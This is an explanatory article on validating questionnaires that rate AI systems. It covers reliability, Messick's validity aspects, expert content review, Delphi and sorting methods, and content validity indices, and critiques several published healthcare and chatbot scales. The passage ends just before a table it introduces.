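# Validating questionnaires that rate AI systems: Cronbach's alpha, content validity and expert review

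## What a questionnaire about an AI system measures and what validation has to show

A rating questionnaire for AI systems is a fixed list of questions or statements about a system or its output, each answered on a numbered scale, most often 1 to 5. An ordinary user or a specialist may fill it in, and sometimes another AI model does. Researchers use the scores to compare systems, and hospitals or companies may use them to decide whether to adopt one. Validation means gathering evidence that the scores measure what people take them to measure. Its methods come from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that deals with measurement by tests and questionnaires. Psychologists developed most of these methods to measure people, so a questionnaire can pass the usual checks and still be poor at telling one AI system from another.

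*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* compares six large language models (AI systems that generate text) on 50 questions from the German guideline on oral cavity cancer. Each model answered every question three times, which gave 900 answers. Three reviewers scored each answer for accuracy, comprehensiveness and clarity on a five-point scale.

Each of those three questions is an *item*. The reviewers are the *raters*, and the answer or model they rate is the *target*. A *construct* is the quality that the researchers want to measure, such as accuracy or trustworthiness. In validation, a *scale* is a set of items whose scores a researcher adds or averages to measure one construct. The three items above would become a scale if a researcher averaged their scores into a single measure of answer quality, but the researcher would have to justify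 the average because a clear answer can be wrong.

### Raters, items and systems

Questionnaire data about AI systems vary by rater, item and answer. In the cancer study, 3 raters scored 900 answers on 3 items, which gives 8,100 scores. The answers came from six models, with 150 from each. The data are like a stack of spreadsheets, one per answer, with a row for each rater and a column for each item. Most standard statistics need a single sheet, so the researcher has to combine the stack into one. How they do this determines whether a reliability figure describes differences between people or between AI systems. If users rate only one chatbot, the figure can't describe differences between systems.

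What a questionnaire measures also depends heavily on who the raters are. Some instruments ask users about a system as a whole. The Human-Computer Trust Scale has 12 items on how far a person trusts an "intelligent" system, and the answers depend on the user's temperament and experience as well as on the machine. Other instruments ask experts to judge particular outputs. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) introduced PDSQI-9, with which physicians rate AI-written summaries of a patient's notes on nine attributes, eight of them on five-point scales and one (stigmatizing language) as yes or no. Unlike a feeling of trust, these ratings can be shown to be wrong, because a physician can check the summary against the notes.

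AI models also rate outputs, a practice often called "LLM as judge". *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines it using measurement theory's distinction between random error, which makes repeated applications of the same procedure disagree and so lowers reliability, and systematic error, or bias, which lowers validity. A judge model that returns the same score every time has no random error, but it may still be biased.

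A rating questionnaire records a rater's judgment of a model. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) covers the separate subject of tests that language models take themselves, using tests of sexism, racism and morality. In these, the model is the respondent and the construct is something about its own answers.

### True score, error and reliability

Suppose a reviewer gives an answer a 4 for accuracy. Classical test theory, the traditional model of such scores, splits the 4 into two parts:

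X = T + E

X is the observed score, the number on the form. T is the true score, which the theory defines as the average that the same target would receive over an endless series of independent ratings. E is the error, meaning whatever pushed this one rating above or below that average, such as tiredness or a misread word. Errors average out to zero, and the theory takes them to be uncorrelated with true scores. The variances (the usual measure of how widely scores spread) therefore add up:

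Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E)

Reliability is the part of the spread that comes from true scores:

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

Reliability runs from 0 to 1, and its square root equals the correlation between observed and true scores, so a reliability of 0.64 means a correlation of 0.8. Researchers cannot observe true scores directly, so they estimate reliability from repeated ratings, agreement between raters, or how closely the items of a scale vary together. Cronbach's alpha is based on the last of these.

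Reliability depends on the systems being rated as much as on the questionnaire. If the true scores of six chatbots have a variance of 0.8 and the raters' errors have a variance of 0.2, reliability is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. If the same raters use the same questionnaire on six chatbots that are nearly equally good, with a true variance of 0.05, and make errors of the same size, reliability is only 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.2) = 0.2.

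A narrow range of scores seems to have lowered reliability in *Beyond accuracy*, a study of language models that answered questions about health after childbirth. Three clinical experts, who had calibrated their scoring beforehand, rated the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Their reliability was poor for correctness and safety. The researchers' explanation is that nearly all answers to standard guideline questions scored high, so the experts had only subtle differences to agree or disagree about. The PDSQI-9 figures fit this explanation. On the item that rates whether a summary is comprehensible, no summary received a 1, the median was 5, and the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC, the reliability of ratings that several raters give to the same targets) was 0.500. On the citation item, where scores covered the whole scale, the ICC was 0.947. Current models write fluently,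 so items about clarity are likely to have this problem often.

### Reliable scores that measure the wrong thing

The term "true score" is misleading, because T is a long-run average that need not be correct. If all the reviewers in a study tend to give longer answers higher marks for accuracy, that bias becomes part of T. It may even raise reliability, because it adds consistent differences between targets. Validity depends on whether those differences reflect accuracy.

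This is why textbooks call high reliability a necessary but not sufficient condition for high validity, a rule that *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* repeats. It is necessary because scores that are mostly noise cannot track the construct. In the medical literature, however, "reliability" can mean something else. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, use it for the qualities of a model that lead a rater to trust it, such as accuracy and safety, and not for the variance ratio.

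### Validity as support for a use

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick described validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations people make of scores and the actions they base on them. In this view, validity belongs to the meaning of the scores, which depends on the respondents and the setting as well as the items. A "validated questionnaire" is therefore not validated permanently. Messick had already written in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990) that validity is "a matter of degree, not all or none" and that new findings can strengthen or undermine it.

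Messick wrote mainly about tests of people, but he used "scores" to cover objects as well, such as the quality of artistic products. His account of validity therefore applies fairly easily to chatbot answers. Under it, the same scores can support one use but not another. For example, physicians' ratings might be decent evidence about which of two models writes the better summary but weak evidence that either is safe to use on a ward.

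Two things chiefly threaten such an interpretation. *Construct underrepresentation* means that the questionnaire is too narrow. For example, a form for rating clinical summaries is too narrow if it has no item on omissions, since a summary can leave out a diagnosis and still read well. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that the scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. Raters may give polished prose a higher score for accuracy, or mark an answer down just because they know a machine wrote it. Messick warned that both threats operate in every assessment.

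Messick divided validity evidence into six aspects. The PDSQI-9 developers used his framework as a guide, so their study shows what each aspect can look like in practice.

| Aspect | Question to settle | Evidence for PDSQI-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items belong to the construct and cover it? | A nine-member panel revised the items over three rounds |
| Substantive | Do the scores behave as a theory of the task predicts? | Summaries of longer notes scored lower for brevity and organization (correlations of about −0.2) |
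| Structural | Does the scoring match the structure of the construct? | Factor analysis and Cronbach's alpha (0.879) |
| Generalizability | Would other raters, tasks or settings give similar scores? | Agreement among physicians (ICC 0.867) |
| External | Do the scores relate to outside measures as expected? | Scores separated the best summaries from the worst (p < 0.001) |
| Consequential | What follows from using the scores, and for whom? | No analysis |

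The evidence in the fifth row shows only that the form can tell good summaries from ones with deliberate errors, because the developers had prompted the weaker models to make such errors. A buyer choosing between two competent products needs evidence that the form can detect smaller differences. The developers call their result "discriminant validity", but for Messick discriminant evidence means that a measure is distinct from measures of *other* constructs, for example that a score for accuracy is more than a score for fluency under another name.

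Some specialists, as Messick acknowledged, did not accept the last row because they thought social consequences overburden the concept of validity. He answered that values had always been part of the meaning of scores, and that leaving them out only hides them. He also narrowed the dispute by arguing that a harmful result does not in itself make a use of scores invalid, but does count against validity when it comes from a fault in the measurement, such as either of the two threats above.

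An earlier validation may not hold for a new group of raters. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, in *On a Scale of 1 to 5*, tested published scales on 122 people in the United States before a study of chatbot users. One was a 12-item scale of AI literacy, which measures the user, not the system. Of its 66 pairs of items, 47 correlated too weakly, and the team dropped the scale although its developers had validated it. The Human-Computer Trust Scale performed better, but the team found three underlying factors where its developers had found four. A sample of 122 is modest for this kind of analysis, so chance may explain some of the mismatch, though it is less likely to explain 47 weak pairs out of 66.

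### The usual steps

Questionnaire developers mostly follow the same steps, which Graziotin, Lenberg and colleagues (2020) set out for software researchers in *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering*. They define the construct, including what falls outside it, and write a pool of items, usually more than they expect to keep. Subject-matter experts review the items for relevance and coverage, and the developers often use these judgments to calculate content validity figures. They then pilot the questionnaire with a small group to find wording that raters misread. Next, they run the main study with enough raters and targets to support the analysis. They calculate statistics for single items, run a factor analysis (which infers from the correlations among items how many distinct things they measure), estimate reliability, and then compare the results with other measures or known differences.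 If the results are poor at any stage, they rewrite items or, in bad cases, rethink the construct.

The first step, defining the concept to be measured, is the easiest to skip. *Position* (2025), which argues for treating the evaluation of generative AI as social-science measurement, separates the concept from the instrument that measures it, so that people can debate what a word like "fairness" should cover before they debate the wording of items. Without that step, studies can use the same label for different things. Yang and colleagues found studies that all rated "usefulness" but defined it so differently that the reviewers had to classify it as relevance in some cases and as completeness or clarity in others.

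In health research, developers can also use COSMIN (Consensus-based Standards for the selection of health Measurement Instruments), which an international panel of experts agreed on. It groups the properties of a questionnaire into reliability, validity and responsiveness (the ability to detect change over time) and provides checklists for judging the quality of validation studies.

### What studies of AI in healthcare do in practice

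Many evaluations skip most of this validation. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies from a search that ended in February 2024. Most had people judge 100 outputs or fewer, and most had 20 raters or fewer. Only three recruited more than 50 raters. In clinical decision support, where errors can do direct harm, the medians were 2 raters and 22 outputs. Blinding, which guards against one source of irrelevant variance, was used in 41 studies, while 20 were unblinded and 80 gave no information (the three counts add up to 141). Researchers tested for differences between scores more often than they checked whether the raters agreed. In the review's count of statistical methods, 17 studies ran a t-test, five computed Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two raters, and three computed an ICC.

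The introduction to *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* states these findings more strongly than the review did. It cites the review as showing a lack of sample-size calculations and inadequate training of raters. Tam and colleagues gave no count of studies without a sample-size calculation, and they wrote that the studies reported too little about training to tell whether raters had received enough. That is a fair criticism of the reporting, but it does not show that the training was inadequate.

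The PDSQI-9 developers correctly identified a weakness in the review's advice on sample size. Tam and colleagues recommend at least 130 outputs for clinical decision support and 100 for uses such as patient education, figures they took from the 75th percentile of the studies they had reviewed. These figures reflect past practice, so if the earlier studies were too small, the recommended samples are too small as well. The review's advice on raters is also slightly inconsistent, with six for clinical applications in the general recommendation and seven in the worked example on emergency-department notes.

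More recent work looks much the same. In the 71 studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed, published up to July 2025, panels generally had five raters or fewer, and 23 studies relied on a rubric that the researchers had written themselves. Only two relied on a validated instrument alone, though 14 others combined several methods, in some cases including a published scale. Five never defined the qualities their raters scored.

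Research on ordinary users has similar gaps. Tolsdorf and colleagues reviewed 43 studies of how fair people think AI systems are. Nineteen measured fairness with a single item, so no one could check whether items vary together, and only one of the 43 included even a partial validation.

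## How subject-matter experts review the items

Experts review the items after they are written and before they are tested on raters. This review supplies most of the evidence for *content validity*, the degree to which the items are relevant to the construct and cover all of it. It needs only a few people and a survey form, but developers often rush it. *Content Validation Guidelines* (Colquitt, Sabey and colleagues, 2019) gives one possible reason that many scales in organizational psychology match their constructs poorly, which is that scholars tend to put more work into reliability and factor structure than into content.

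### What the panel does

The developers first give the panel a written definition of the construct so that all the experts judge the items against the same idea. Zickar (2020), in *Measurement development and evaluation*, advises developers to write this definition in advance and to state how they expect the new scale to relate to scales of neighboring constructs. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, gave their experts a written definition of perceived value alignment, which is how far a person who has used an AI system and seen what it does feels that the system's values, goals and preferences match their own.

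Expert review can show that a questionnaire doesn't clearly define what it measures. Volpato's *Expert Evaluation* contains the votes and comments of eight experts who reviewed a draft 40-item scale of trust in AI in April 2026. One expert wrote that the items did not show a clear way of operationalizing trust, and asked what the items labeled "personalization" were about.

Each expert then rates every item, which may include judging whether it is relevant to the construct, clearly worded and necessary to the scale. Most forms use four points, for example from "not relevant" to "highly relevant", with no middle option so that the expert has to lean one way. Developers usually turn the relevance answers into a content validity index (the share of experts who call an item relevant) and the necessity answers into Lawshe's content validity ratio. Some use a simpler form. For example, Volpato's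 experts voted to keep, drop or reword each item.

The form also needs space for comments, because relevance ratings may not reveal that an item is badly written. *Development of A Comprehensive Evaluation Scale for LLM-Powered Counseling Chatbots* (2025) introduced CES-LCC, with which users rate chatbots that offer mental health support. Fourteen of the 16 expert reviewers gave the draft item "The chatbot provides accurate and helpful information" a 4 or 5 for relevance. One expert pointed out that an answer can be accurate without being helpful. The developers split the item in two, and split four others for similar reasons.

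Experts' comments also show how they use the rating scale. Two members of the CES-LCC panel said they thought all the items were relevant but had marked some down only to make their favorites stand out. A developer who drops an item because of its low average is acting partly on rating habits like this.

Experts can also be right that an item is relevant even though it is useless for comparing AI systems. In the second round of the same study, 80% of the experts rated an item about the chatbot's correct grammar and spelling as relevant, and it stayed in the scale. Current chatbots rarely misspell anything, so nearly all of them will probably score close to the maximum on this item. A developer who wants to compare systems could ask the panel whether competing products are likely to differ on an item, but the usual form doesn't include that question.

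After the review, the developers rewrite, drop and add items. They should then show the new version to judges again. Schmitz and Storey (2020) call this "wash, rinse, and repeat until clean" in *Empirical Test Guidelines for Content Validity*.

### Relevance and coverage

Experts rate only the items on the form, so their ratings can show whether each item belongs but not whether an item is missing. Suppose a panel rated the nine items of PDSQI-9, the instrument for AI-written clinical summaries, and someone then deleted "Thorough", the item on whether a summary covers all the patient's pertinent issues. The ratings of the other eight items would not change. If "Thorough" had received the lowest rating, the average would rise even though the form no longer had an item on omissions.

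*Development of a Comprehensive Evaluation Scale for LLM-Powered Counseling Chatbots* describes CES-LCC, whose first draft had 18 items, two for each of nine dimensions such as trust and emotional support. All 16 experts rated the item about whether the chatbot understands what the user is saying as relevant, with an average of 4.88 out of 5. No item asked whether the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, so the ratings could not reveal that gap. An expert raised it in a free comment, and the developers wrote three items on memory. In the second round, at least 93% of the experts rated each memory item as relevant, and the three averaged between 4.67 and 4.80, compared with 4.32 for all items in that round. Altogether, first-round comments led the developers to add 12 items, and the ratings led them to remove six.

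Dropping items that experts rate as less relevant can also leave gaps in a questionnaire. The CES-LCC developers kept an item if at least 75% of the experts rated it 4 or 5 and the ratings were not too spread out. Both items on ease of use reached only 62.5%, so the developers dropped the whole dimension. One expert had asked what "easy" meant, which seems to be a wording problem that the developers might have fixed. The only remaining item on the subject measures overall satisfaction with the chatbot's usability.

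*Preliminary Psychometric Scale Development Using the Mixed Methods Delphi Technique*, by Dragostinov, Harðardóttir and colleagues, describes a scale that measures people's general willingness to trust other people. Several items on distrust failed to win enough agreement from the experts, but the researchers kept some of them because the items that did reach agreement hardly touched on distrust. This was reasonable because expert agreement is measured one item at a time, so it doesn't show whether the whole set covers the concept.

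Whether a topic is missing also depends on how the developers define the construct. Some CES-LCC experts wanted items on privacy and data security. Others thought these matters had more to do with how a company deploys the chatbot, and the developers left them out. The scale does ask users whether they feel safe sharing personal matters, but that feeling is poor evidence of where their data goes.

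The simplest way to check coverage is to ask experts an open question about what is missing, preferably before they are tired. A stronger check uses a content specification, a list of the topics the items have to cover, which the developers write before the items. The panel can compare the items with this list and see which topics have none. Zickar notes that the value of a content specification is easiest to see in high-stakes educational tests, where whole teams write the questions.

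### Who counts as an expert

At least four kinds of knowledge are useful for reviewing an instrument that rates AI. A physician knows which omissions from a patient summary are dangerous. Someone who works with language models knows that they invent references, and a specialist in questionnaires will notice when one item contains two questions. Ordinary users know how the system behaves in daily use and whether they understand the wording. Few people have all four kinds of knowledge, so developers usually need a mixed panel.

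The 16 members of the CES-LCC panel were all based in Italy. Eight were researchers, six were AI developers and two were psychologists. Members needed three years of professional experience, publications or contributions to industry, and familiarity with language models. These requirements exclude most people who would use a counseling chatbot for help with stress.

Experts on different panels can disagree about whether an item is relevant. Only seven of the 16 CES-LCC experts thought it relevant to ask whether a user believes the chatbot has their "best interests at heart". Some objected to language that treats a chatbot as if it had a mind, and the developers dropped the item. One of Volpato's eight experts, reviewing a different scale, proposed adding almost the same statement.

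Volpato's experts also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that runs from about 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.055 for their votes. Any two experts cast the same vote on about 55% of the items, compared with about 52% expected by chance. This is less serious than it sounds, because 213 of the 320 votes were "keep" and only 19 were "drop". The experts thought most of the items usable but could not agree on which ones to reword. The majority verdicts (31 items to keep, 8 to reword and 1 to drop) make the panel look more united than it was. The dropped item received three votes to drop, three to reword and two to keep, and Volpato had decided to drop items in such ties.

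### Seven experts for a value-alignment scale

Hegemann and colleagues recruited seven unpaid experts through their professional network. Each needed at least one peer-reviewed publication on value alignment or on scale development. The group included four doctoral researchers, two postdocs and one faculty member, aged 25 to 41. Each rated their own expertise in both fields from 1 to 5.

| Experts who rated themselves 4 or 5 in | Number |
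|---|---|
| Both scale development and AI alignment | 3 |
| Scale development only | 1 |
| AI alignment only | 1 |
| Neither | 2 |

Self-ratings are a crude measure, and the two people in the last row may be modest. But their ratings of the items counted as much as anyone else's, and they made up more than a quarter of the seven-person panel. Hegemann and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the figures that let readers raise this point.

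The experts read the definition and rated 274 candidate items for relevance on a four-point scale. The researchers kept the 106 items with an average above 2.5, the middle of the scale. This rule was lenient, because an item could pass even if four of the seven experts placed it in the lower half. For example, ratings of 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 average 2.57. One item that passed was about whether the user can influence the system's decisions, which is closer to control than to shared values. The researchers removed it much later, when they found that users' answers to it correlated only weakly with their answers to related items.

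Statistics from users can identify items that do not fit, but they cannot show which items are missing. The pool came from questionnaires on related subjects such as teamwork and cooperation, so it may have inherited their gaps. The experts could say whether any part of the construct was missing, but only in an optional question after all 274 ratings. They suggested kinds of values, such as privacy and autonomy, and a range of tasks and settings. The researchers used these suggestions to choose six scenarios for testing the items, but they do not report adding any items in response.

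Hegemann and colleagues reduced the 106 items to a final scale of 13, mainly by statistical criteria, and they describe no later stage at which experts checked whether the remaining items still covered the definition. Because the expert study assessed the larger pool, it supports the relevance of the 13 items, each of which passed its cut, but it is weak evidence that together they cover perceived value alignment.

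### Delphi rounds

The Delphi method is a way to seek agreement among experts without putting them in a room together. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organization, devised it for a military project. Each expert answers a survey alone. A coordinator then sends the group a summary of the answers without names, and the experts answer again. Anonymity keeps the most senior or forceful member from deciding the outcome.

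Dragostinov and colleagues followed this pattern. Six members of the research team first cut 178 items from existing questionnaires to 47, partly to save the experts time. Then 28 experts rated the relevance of each item. Before the second round, each expert received a table with their own ratings next to the group's mean and median. The researchers counted an item as relevant if at least 70% of the experts called it relevant and no more than 15% called it irrelevant. There is no agreed standard, so they used limits from other Delphi studies. In the first round, 25 of the 47 items passed. In the second, after five experts had dropped out, 6 of 26 passed. The final list had 33 items.

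Agreement in a later Delphi round is hard to interpret, because experts who have seen the median may move toward it because the others persuaded them or just because it is easier. In the CES-LCC study, which ran a two-round Delphi online, many of the items that the experts rated in the second round were also their own suggestions from the first, so it is not surprising that they found them relevant. An outside panel's ratings of the same items would be more informative.

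### The sorting task

Another method does without relevance ratings. Anderson and Gerbing proposed it in 1991 for questionnaires that measure several constructs. Judges see the items without their labels and assign each one to the construct they think it belongs to. Two figures then summarize how well an item did:

psa = n_c / N

csv = (n_c − n_o) / N

The proportion of substantive agreement, psa = n_c/N, is the share of judges who assign an item to its intended construct, where N is the number of judges and n_c is the number who chose that construct. The substantive validity coefficient, csv = (n_c − n_o)/N, also takes into account n_o, the largest number of judges who chose any one wrong construct. It is negative when more judges chose that wrong construct than the intended one.

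Suppose 15 of 20 judges place an item correctly, so its psa is 15/20 = 0.75. If four of the other five choose the same wrong construct and the fifth chooses a different wrong one, the csv is (15 − 4)/20 = 0.55. If all five choose the same wrong construct, the csv is (15 − 5)/20 = 0.50. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2026) uses minimums of 0.72 for psa and 0.51 for csv, taken from criteria published by Colquitt and colleagues. By those minimums, the item passes in the first case and fails in the second, because too many judges choose the same wrong construct.

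Anderson and Gerbing recommended judges without special knowledge. This suits the task, since the people who will fill in the questionnaire usually have none either. The method doesn't test whether the items cover the whole construct, and its result depends on which other constructs the judges can choose from. An item about trust will look more distinctive beside constructs such as speed or price than beside reliability.

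Lau and colleagues used a sorting task to develop their Critical Thinking in AI Use scale. The scale measures people who use AI rather than AI systems. Respondents report, for example, how often they check AI content for correctness. The team adapted 90 items from existing questionnaires on critical thinking, 18 for each of five dimensions (verification, motivation, reflection, skepticism and openness). Three senior authors cut these to 30. Then 24 judges, all students or recent graduates in Singapore, sorted the items over four rounds, and the team revised the wording between rounds.

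Of the 30 items, 16 failed in the first round, 7 in the second, 5 in the third and 3 in the last. The team dropped the last 3, leaving 27 items with an average psa of 0.96 and an average csv of 0.93. These figures are excellent, but the last round had only five judges, all research assistants, so an item needed four correct placements to pass. The same averages would result if all five judges agreed on 22 items and, for each of the other five, one judge misplaced the item. The team had also added descriptions of the dimensions to the survey before that round, so part of the improvement may come from better instructions rather than better items.

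When 270 people then answered the 27 items, a factor analysis supported only three of the five dimensions (verification, motivation and reflection), and the team cut the scale to 13 items. The judges had been able to tell skepticism from verification, but respondents' answers did not separate the two. Sorting shows that an item's wording points to the intended idea, but it can't show that respondents treat that idea as separate from the others.

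### The PDSQI-9 panel and the question of independence

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* describes a "semi-Delphi" process of three rounds with nine stakeholders. Three were physicians who also specialize in clinical informatics. The others were two software developers, two data scientists, a quality improvement specialist and a computational linguist.

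In the first round, the panel reviewed the literature and chose to start from PDQI-9, an established form for rating physicians' notes. The members listed what a good summary needs and where language models tend to fail, such as by inventing or omitting facts. They removed two PDQI-9 attributes, "Up-to-Date" and "Consistent", because other attributes now covered them, and added one on stigmatizing language and one on citations. In the second round, they refined the definitions and wrote scoring instructions. In the third round, three senior physicians tried out the form, and the panel resolved disagreements until all three accepted the wording.

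This process dealt with coverage better than the value-alignment study did. The developers published a table that links each attribute to problems known from the literature ("Thorough" goes with omission, for example), so readers can look for problems that no attribute covers. But they report no relevance ratings or content validity index, so readers can't tell how strongly the panel supported any item. They also don't describe anonymous voting or a summary of ratings between rounds, the main features of a Delphi study.

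The panel was not independent. The initials of all nine members match those of authors of the paper, four of whom list an affiliation with Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software. The three physicians who tested whether the form was clear had helped write its definitions as panel members, and they later trained the raters in person. The raters agreed closely, but some of that agreement may come from the training, and it does not show that a physician at another hospital would read the form the same way.

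Outside reviewers would have tested this. They have no stake in keeping an item, and because they have only the written definition to go on, they notice when it leaves out something the developers take for granted. A nurse or a patient might also have raised points that did not occur to nine people from medicine and software.

There is still a good case for using insiders. People who knew how language models go wrong contributed the attribute on citations and the attention to invented facts. Outsiders shown only the old PDQI-9 items would probably have rated most of them relevant, and might not have mentioned what was missing unless asked. Insiders are also willing to work through many revisions, while unpaid outsiders may drop out or hurry through 274 items.

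Insiders are best at writing the items and outsiders at judging them, and Lau and colleagues and Dragostinov and colleagues both used them in that order. *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries* describes a form for rating the summaries that physicians write when patients leave the hospital. It reports that a panel of authors condensed 43 criteria into the form's 12 items. Five physicians who had not helped develop the form then used it on 20 summaries, which tested whether outsiders could apply it but not whether it had the right items.

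The missing step for PDSQI-9 would take little work. A few physicians and AI specialists from other institutions could list what they would expect such a form to include, then rate its nine items for relevance.

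## How expert ratings become content validity figures, and how many experts are needed

A panel's ratings form a grid, with a row for each item and a column for each expert. Developers summarize the grid in a few figures, use them to decide which items to keep, and publish them as evidence of content validity. The usual figures are the content validity index (I-CVI for one item, S-CVI for the whole scale), Lawshe's content validity ratio (CVR) and Aiken's V. Each leaves out different information, so an item can score well on one and badly on another.

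Suppose five experts review four items for a form nurses will use to rate a chatbot's answers to patients. Each expert rates every item's relevance from 1 (not relevant) to 4 (highly relevant) and classifies the item as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary.

| Item | Relevance ratings | I-CVI | Aiken's V | "Essential" votes | CVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is factually correct | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5 | 1.00 |
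| The answer leaves out nothing important | 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 4 | 0.60 |
| The answer is easy to understand | 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 3 | 0.20 |
| The answer is polite | 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 1 | −0.60 |

### Figures for a single item

The I-CVI is the share of experts who rate an item 3 or 4. Four of the five did so for "easy to understand", so its I-CVI is 4/5 = 0.80. Studies use cut-offs such as 0.70, 0.78 and 0.79, but with five experts these all require at least four to rate the item 3 or 4, because three would give only 0.60.

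The CVR uses the votes on whether the item is essential:

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

Here n is the number of experts who call the item essential and N is the size of the panel. For the item on omissions, the CVR is (4 − 2.5)/2.5 = 0.60. The psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed the ratio in 1975. It contains the same information as a percentage, but *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio* (Ayre and Scally, 2014) explains that Lawshe liked it because a value above zero immediately shows that more than half the panel agrees the item is essential. The CVR is a stricter test than the I-CVI, since an expert who thinks politeness is relevant but not essential raises the item's I-CVI and lowers its CVR.

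Aiken's V rescales the average rating so that it runs from 0 to 1:

V = (average rating − lowest possible rating) / (highest possible rating − lowest possible rating)

"Easy to understand" has an average rating of 3.2, so V = (3.2 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.73. Unlike the I-CVI, V distinguishes a 3 from a 4. If all five experts gave an item a 3, its I-CVI would be 1.00 but its V only 0.67. That is below the common cut-off of 0.70 for V given in a package manual on R-universe, a repository of statistical software. Conversely, ratings of 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2 give a V of 0.73, which passes, but an I-CVI of 0.60, which fails under most rules.

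On a four-point scale, a V of 0.70 corresponds to an average rating of 3.1. The minimum average of 2.5 that Hegemann and colleagues set for their value-alignment items corresponds to a V of only 0.50.

### Two figures with one name

The S-CVI summarizes the I-CVIs of all the items and can be calculated in two ways. S-CVI/Ave is their average, which for the four items above is (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.80 + 0.60)/4 = 0.85. S-CVI/UA (for "universal agreement") is the share of items that every expert rated 3 or 4, which is 0.50 here because only two of the four items qualify. Polit and Beck (2006), in *The content validity index*, found that nurse researchers were using both methods and that readers could not always tell which one had produced a published figure.

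Universal agreement also becomes less likely as the panel grows. If each expert independently has a 90% chance of rating any item relevant, S-CVI/Ave will be about 0.90 for any panel size, but S-CVI/UA will be about 0.73 (0.9³) with three experts, 0.59 with five and 0.35 with ten. A developer who reports only universal agreement therefore has a reason to recruit fewer experts.

It is best to report both S-CVI/UA and S-CVI/Ave, as Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) do in *Exploring the application of generative artificial intelligence in nursing* for a questionnaire about how Chinese nurses use generative AI. Six nursing professionals rated the items. The I-CVIs ran from 0.833 to 1.000, S-CVI/UA was 0.833 and S-CVI/Ave was 0.972. These figures are consistent with each other. The lowest I-CVI is 5/6, so at least five of the six experts rated each item relevant. The S-CVI/UA shows that all six agreed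 on five-sixths of the items, so the remaining sixth each had an I-CVI of 5/6. The average is therefore 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 5/6 = 0.972, which matches the reported S-CVI/Ave.

A high average can hide a bad item. *The I-KAPCAM-AI-Q* (Cofini, Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) reports an S-CVI/Ave of 0.98 from 18 reviewers for a 29-item Italian questionnaire on physicians' knowledge of AI and attitudes toward it. If all 18 reviewers rated all 29 items, about ten of their 522 ratings were unfavorable. If all ten were for the same item, only eight reviewers would have found it relevant, and the average would still be 0.98. Cofini and colleagues also set a minimum I-CVI of 0.79 for each item, which would catch an item like that.

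### Agreement by chance

Experts who rated an item by tossing coins would sometimes agree. With five experts, each pattern of approvals and rejections would have a probability of (1/2)⁵ = 1/32. Exactly four approvals can occur in five ways, one for each possible dissenter, so the probability of this result is 5/32, or about 0.16.

Modified kappa, which Polit, Beck and Owen recommended in *Is the CVI an Acceptable Indicator of Content Validity?* (2007), adjusts the I-CVI for this:

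modified kappa = (I-CVI − Pc) / (1 − Pc)

Pc is the probability that exactly the observed number of experts would approve the item by chance. For "easy to understand", with four approvals out of five, Pc is 5/32 and modified kappa is (0.80 − 0.156)/(1 − 0.156) = 0.76. For "polite", with three approvals out of five, Pc is 10/32 and modified kappa is (0.60 − 0.3125)/(1 − 0.3125) = 0.42. Polit, Beck and Owen call a value above 0.74 excellent and one between 0.40 and 0.59 fair.

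The adjustment is a little odd because it subtracts the probability of one particular outcome from a share of experts, which is a different kind of quantity. Its effect also shrinks quickly as the panel grows, and with ten or more experts it makes very little difference. For example, when eight of ten experts approve an item, modified kappa is 0.79 and the I-CVI is 0.80.

Lawshe's method uses the same coin-tossing model to test significance. The developer calculates the probability that coin-tossers would produce at least as many "essential" votes as the panel did, and keeps the item only if that probability is 5% or less. For four of five votes, the probability is 5/32 for exactly four plus 1/32 for all five, or 6/32 (about 19%). This is far above 5%, so a panel of five has to be unanimous.

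An item endorsed by four of five experts can be rated "excellent" under modified kappa and still fail Lawshe's test. The results differ because modified kappa describes how far this panel's agreement lies above a chance level, but not how easily another panel might have voted differently. Experts also answer different questions under the two methods (relevance for modified kappa, necessity for Lawshe's test), but that doesn't explain the difference. "Excellent" is too generous for a result that five experts voting by coin toss would match or beat about one time in five.

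If five experts chose among the four points at random, Aiken's V would be 0.70 or more in 121 of the 1,024 possible sets of ratings, or about 12%. The cut-off has to be at least 0.87 to bring that chance below 5%. In the example, the item on omissions only just reaches 0.87, and "easy to understand" falls short even though it passes the usual cut-off.

### Panel size as a sampling question

Doing better than coin-tossing is a low standard, since real experts usually have opinions. It is more useful to estimate from the panel's votes how all the similar experts the developers could have asked would vote.

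If a share p of experts would approve an item, the chance that five experts picked at random all approve it is p⁵. This chance is 2.5% when p is 0.48, so if all five approve, the exact two-sided 95% confidence interval for p has a lower bound of 0.48. The interval is the range of true shares that the result does not rule out. If all N experts on a panel approve, the lower bound is 0.025^(1/N), which is 0.69 for ten experts.

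The next table compares this bound with the critical values that Ayre and Scally calculated for the CVR. The probabilities in the fourth column assume that each expert chooses a rating by tossing a coin.

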